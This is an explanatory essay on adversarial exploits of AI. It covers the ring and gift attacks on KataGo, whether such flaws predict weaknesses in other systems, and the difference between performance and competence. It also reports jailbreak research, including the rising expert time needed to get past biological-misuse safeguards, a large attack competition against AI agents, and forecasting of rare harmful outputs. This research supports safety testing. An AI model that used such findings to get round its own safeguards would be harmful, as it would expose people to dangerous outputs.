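If both sides would make the same bets on future games, they disagree only about a word. This was largely true of the argument over the explainer's title. The critic praised the attack and said the objection was only to the terms "solved" and "unsolved", and the author renamed the post. To game theorists, solving a game means working out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. AI researchers sometimes use the word loosely for any game at which programs beat people.

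Much of the argument over "superhuman" is about how to use the word. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's developer, said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Someone who knows about the ring trick and refuses to call KataGo superhuman would probably predict the same results as Gleave and Wu. Their phrases are still more useful than a plain yes or no, because readers who hear only "superhuman" may not expect the losses, while "not superhuman" may make them think professionals have a good chance in ordinary games.

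The explainer's author also asked for a word for the quality that chess has and the video game StarCraft lacks where AI is concerned. If that quality includes having no exploit like KataGo's, then applying the word to chess implies that top chess programs have no such exploit. Researchers could test this by training an adversary against one of them.

In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that before the Go attack succeeded, about half the people who offered an opinion thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw, while the other half thought flaws obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. The second group was right that flaws existed, but this one wasn't easy to find. After blocking the passing attack, the team considered cancelling the next training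 run but let it continue, partly because some processors were idle. The adversary started winning a few days later.

They also disagreed about how hard the flaw would be to fix. In February 2023, the blog post *Superhuman AI in the game Go* (2023) noted that most reporting expected an easy fix, and predicted that it would be harder than most people thought. That July, a commenter on the researchers' post called the attack "a curiosity at best" and said new training would almost certainly solve the problem. The February prediction was more accurate, since a newly trained ring attack still beat KataGo's repaired network from May 2024.

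Another commenter asked whether the sceptic would give odds of 1,000 to 1 against anyone finding a new flaw after 50 researcher-years of work. The sceptic declined to make a claim that broad and said the comment had been about rings. Those odds would have been a bad bet, because within a year the researchers had published the gift attack, which does not involve rings.

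## Whether an exploit in one system predicts weakness in others

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that if they succeeded, many other AI systems would probably be vulnerable too. The attack worked, but how far this result applies to other systems depends on whether Go really is a hard case for an attacker.

### The argument from Go to other AI

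Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to expect a Go program to be robust. Go programs play far better than any human, so they have a large margin of skill. An attacker has few options each turn, at most 361 points and a pass. Because Go is a contest, playing well and withstanding an opponent should be the same skill, whereas training an image classifier to resist attacks may make it worse at recognising ordinary pictures. After the cyclic attack, KataGo's developers knew exactly what they had to stop, and a novice can easily learn to stop it.

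Wang and colleagues add that self-play should already have exposed any exploit that is easy to find. KataGo also examines many alternatives before each move, and similar techniques can make language models more robust.

KataGo had all these advantages and still lost to ring attacks, even after several repairs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended uses. A language model, for example, accepts any text, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^175 possible prompts of just 35 tokens, more than the roughly 10^172 positions in Go, though most of these prompts are gibberish.

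The Go attacks are a counterexample to the claim that a system far above human level in ordinary use must also be safe from people who look for its flaws. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't establish that every such system has a serious exploit.

Suppose someone considers two theories about highly capable systems equally likely. Under the first, four in five of these systems have a serious exploit, and under the second, one in five do. They should give any particular system a 50% chance of having one. Once they learn that KataGo has one, they should favour the first theory by 4 to 1, and the chance for the next system rises to 68%. Learning that Leela Zero also loses to ring attacks should hardly raise it further, because the two programs are so similar.

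This calculation treats KataGo as a typical system. The attack should raise the figure by more than calculated if KataGo was an unusually hard target, and by less if it was an unusually easy one.

### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their small size is one reason to think so. KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, while large language models can take up hundreds of times as much. A bigger network might have room for a correct way of judging rings as well as the shortcut that usually works. Greater skill, at least, didn't protect the transformer that Tseng's team trained, which became more vulnerable as it got stronger.

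KataGo also learned only from its own games, while language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a good reason not to expect the same blind spots in both. But systems that never trained by self-play have exploits as well. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses image classifiers, which learn from labelled photographs. Researchers slightly altered a picture of an orange, and a classifier labelled it a power drill. Even without an attacker, a classifier labelled an ordinary photograph of an overturned school bus on a wintry road "snowplow".

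The failures of image classifiers are better evidence about AI in general than more wins against Go programs would be, because classifiers have a different task from KataGo and learn it in a different way. But both are neural networks that learned from examples and go badly wrong on some unusual cases.

A stronger objection is that the attackers could practise without limit against a version of KataGo that did not change. A company that hosts a language model can limit how often people query it, watch for suspicious patterns and change the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps updating while its opponents are still looking for an exploit.

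Anyone can download some language models and practise attacking them as much as they like. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open system and then use it against a closed one. Their own adversary transferred poorly to other Go programs, but Pelrine had much more success against them when he played the attack by hand. So limits on practice probably make exploits harder to find without making them any rarer.

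The training method may matter more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods behind strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego might leave fewer weaknesses than self-play does. The Go attacks are only weak evidence about systems trained with those methods.

### Weaknesses and missing abilities

A single failure can show that a language model has a weakness, but it doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, though people often conclude both. If a model gives the wrong answer to a sum, it sometimes gets such sums wrong, but it may still be able to add. The format of the question may have caused the error, or the model may get the same sum right nine times in ten.

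Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. An adult who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists showed babies puppet shows so that they only had to watch. The babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float, as if this surprised them.

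A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it can't make the sounds, so researchers had people raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Nine image-recognition networks learned many visual tasks easily but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed at chance after a million. The test probably isn't at fault, because the images were very simple and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks.

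Both successes and failures can mislead about ability. A student may pass an exam by cheating, for example. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers use the distinction between performance and ability almost entirely to discount language models' successes, although it is just as good a reason to be careful about their failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can work out that someone holds a false belief. A model not trained to follow instructions may fail to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it gives to the possible answers may show that it can do this.

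The writer Gwern, who published an early guide to prompting OpenAI's GPT-3, summed this up: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate an answer, which partly depends on chance. Gwern added in the July 2020 post, quoted in the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, changing the prompt or settings nearly always worked in the end.

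The maxim resembles an older one by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The two maxims are compatible because a model can have an ability and also a weakness in how it uses that ability.

But one success doesn't always show knowledge. Someone who tries 20 prompts on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly get the right answer at least once from a model that is only guessing. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under suitable conditions. If a prompt that finally works has revealed a capability, it should also work on new questions.

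Taken literally, the maxim also implies that no number of failures could count as evidence against an ability, which is too strong. Nim's failure counted because his teachers had removed the most obvious alternative explanation. As with failed attacks, how much a failure counts depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if it existed.

KataGo's mistakes with rings are partly due to limited search. More search corrected many of them, but in some positions even a very deep search didn't help. Those mistakes look more like missing knowledge.

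### A chatbot's loss to a 1979 chess program

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, play against Video Chess, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console. ChatGPT lost badly on the easiest setting. According to Time Extension's *ChatGPT Lost A Chess Game Against The 48-Year-Old Atari 2600* (2025), Caruso said it confused rooks with bishops and kept losing track of the pieces, even though he had given it a layout of the board.

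ChatGPT's loss to an Atari chess program revealed a real weakness, though the program was just playing chess, not using an exploit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* attributes the loss to poor memory rather than a lack of knowledge, because ChatGPT gave solid advice and explained tactics but forgot which pieces were gone.

One way to test that explanation is to let models look at the board whenever they need to, as *LLM Chess Leaderboard* does in games against a program that picks legal moves at random. Most models from 2024 could still barely compete. They tried illegal moves, took other wrong actions, or failed to win within 200 moves. In an example game on the site, GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model Caruso used, was nearly level on material with the random player when the game ended in a draw after 200 moves. So forgetting the board probably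 wasn't the only problem with models of that generation, and many of them also seem to have been bad at chess.

But the Atari match was poor evidence about language models in general. OpenAI had released a stronger reasoning model, o3, two months earlier, and in August 2025 o3 won a chess exhibition for language models on the data science site Kaggle. Chessdom reports that the organisers also ran more than 40 matches for each pair of models, with text input only, no tools and no check on whether moves were legal. They estimated o3's human rating at 1686, about the level of a decent club player. The weakness hasn't completely gone away, since leading models still lose some games by trying illegal moves, which human players hardly ever do.

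A win at chess can be just as misleading. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model with a grandmaster-level chess rating of 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Without that network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That rating may slightly understate the language model's ability, because it had learned to rely on the network.

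When a newer model succeeds where an older one failed, this shows that the failure wasn't a limit on what such systems could learn. Only getting the older model itself to succeed would show that it had a hidden ability.

Mathematics is the clearest case. Firestone mentions systems that easily solved college-level problems but could fail to add seven ones. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Anyone who concluded from the early mistakes that this kind of AI would never be good at mathematics was wrong, even if they were right about the models they had tested.

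### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a model appears to fail only because the answer key is wrong. Such errors make up a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 problems, but the answer key is wrong on three of those 49. The model will score 46, and three of its four apparent failures will be errors in the key. If a weak model solves only ten of the 50, the same three errors will probably affect at most one of its correct answers, and nearly all of its 40 or so apparent failures will be real.

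Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. This bias is probably small for long calculations, because a wrong answer would be marked right only if it happened to match a mistake in the key. Such matches are common on yes-or-no questions, so testers should also recheck some of the answers marked right on those.

### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

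The most closely studied exploits of language models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. But some systems had become much harder to break. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

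*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents built from 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 100 attempts would all fail only about 3.5% of the time. In practice, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks often transferred from one model to another, and bigger or more capable models weren't much more robust.

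These results are roughly what we would expect from the Go argument, but they don't depend on it. People were jailbreaking chatbots before anyone published the cyclic attack, and direct tests of a language model are much better evidence about that model than an analogy with Go. The analogy is most useful for systems that nobody has tested yet.

Jailbreaks also illustrate Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If a model refuses a request a thousand times and then complies, it had the ability all along, so developers can't conclude from refusals that a model is unable to do something dangerous.

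### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

A company might test a model on 1,000 prompts, see no failures, and release it to people who send millions. By the 3/n rule, the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but that still allows up to 3,000 failures per million prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of prompts by measuring how close each one comes to producing a failure.

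A model's answer to the same prompt varies, so a prompt that seems safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate this chance by repeating the prompt many times, or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Much of the danger usually comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer.

Let p be the chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest prompt in a typical set of n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that −log p often shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimated this factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and assumed the pattern continues for larger n.

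For example, suppose that p is 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 3 to 2, which is a drop of one third. Taking off another third each time gives the forecast for larger sets:

| Number of prompts | −log p | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
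| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 26% |

The researchers tested this on several Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

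Small risks can also add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The main limitation is that the forecasts assume future prompts will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

Developers who search deliberately for failures may find one so rare that no user would ever meet it, or look in the wrong place and miss a common one. They probably need both to forecast failures in ordinary use and to attack the system themselves to test for hostile use.

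### Do people have blind spots like these?

Bizarre errors make machines look very unlike people, even though people make odd errors too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

In several experiments, people viewed images designed to fool machines. The changes in such images are often too small for people to see, or even for a screen to display. Firestone describes how Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by making changes that still fooled several classifiers after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. One altered picture of a cat looked like a dog to people who saw it only briefly.

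In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone used patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the classifier's labels, they agreed with it more often than they would have by chance. They may have thought only that the pattern looked more like a crossword than a bagel, not that it was a real crossword.

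These effects are much milder than KataGo's problem with rings, since they depend on a brief glimpse or a restricted set of answers. But the attacks were also much weaker, because the researchers developed the images against machines and then tried them on people, just as Wang's team tried its adversary on Go programs it hadn't trained against. Nobody can keep a person unchanged while querying them millions of times, so people may have worse weaknesses that no one has found.

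People can limit the damage from such mistakes. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog at a glance can look again, and a Go player who loses a large ring of stones once will probably watch for them in the next game.
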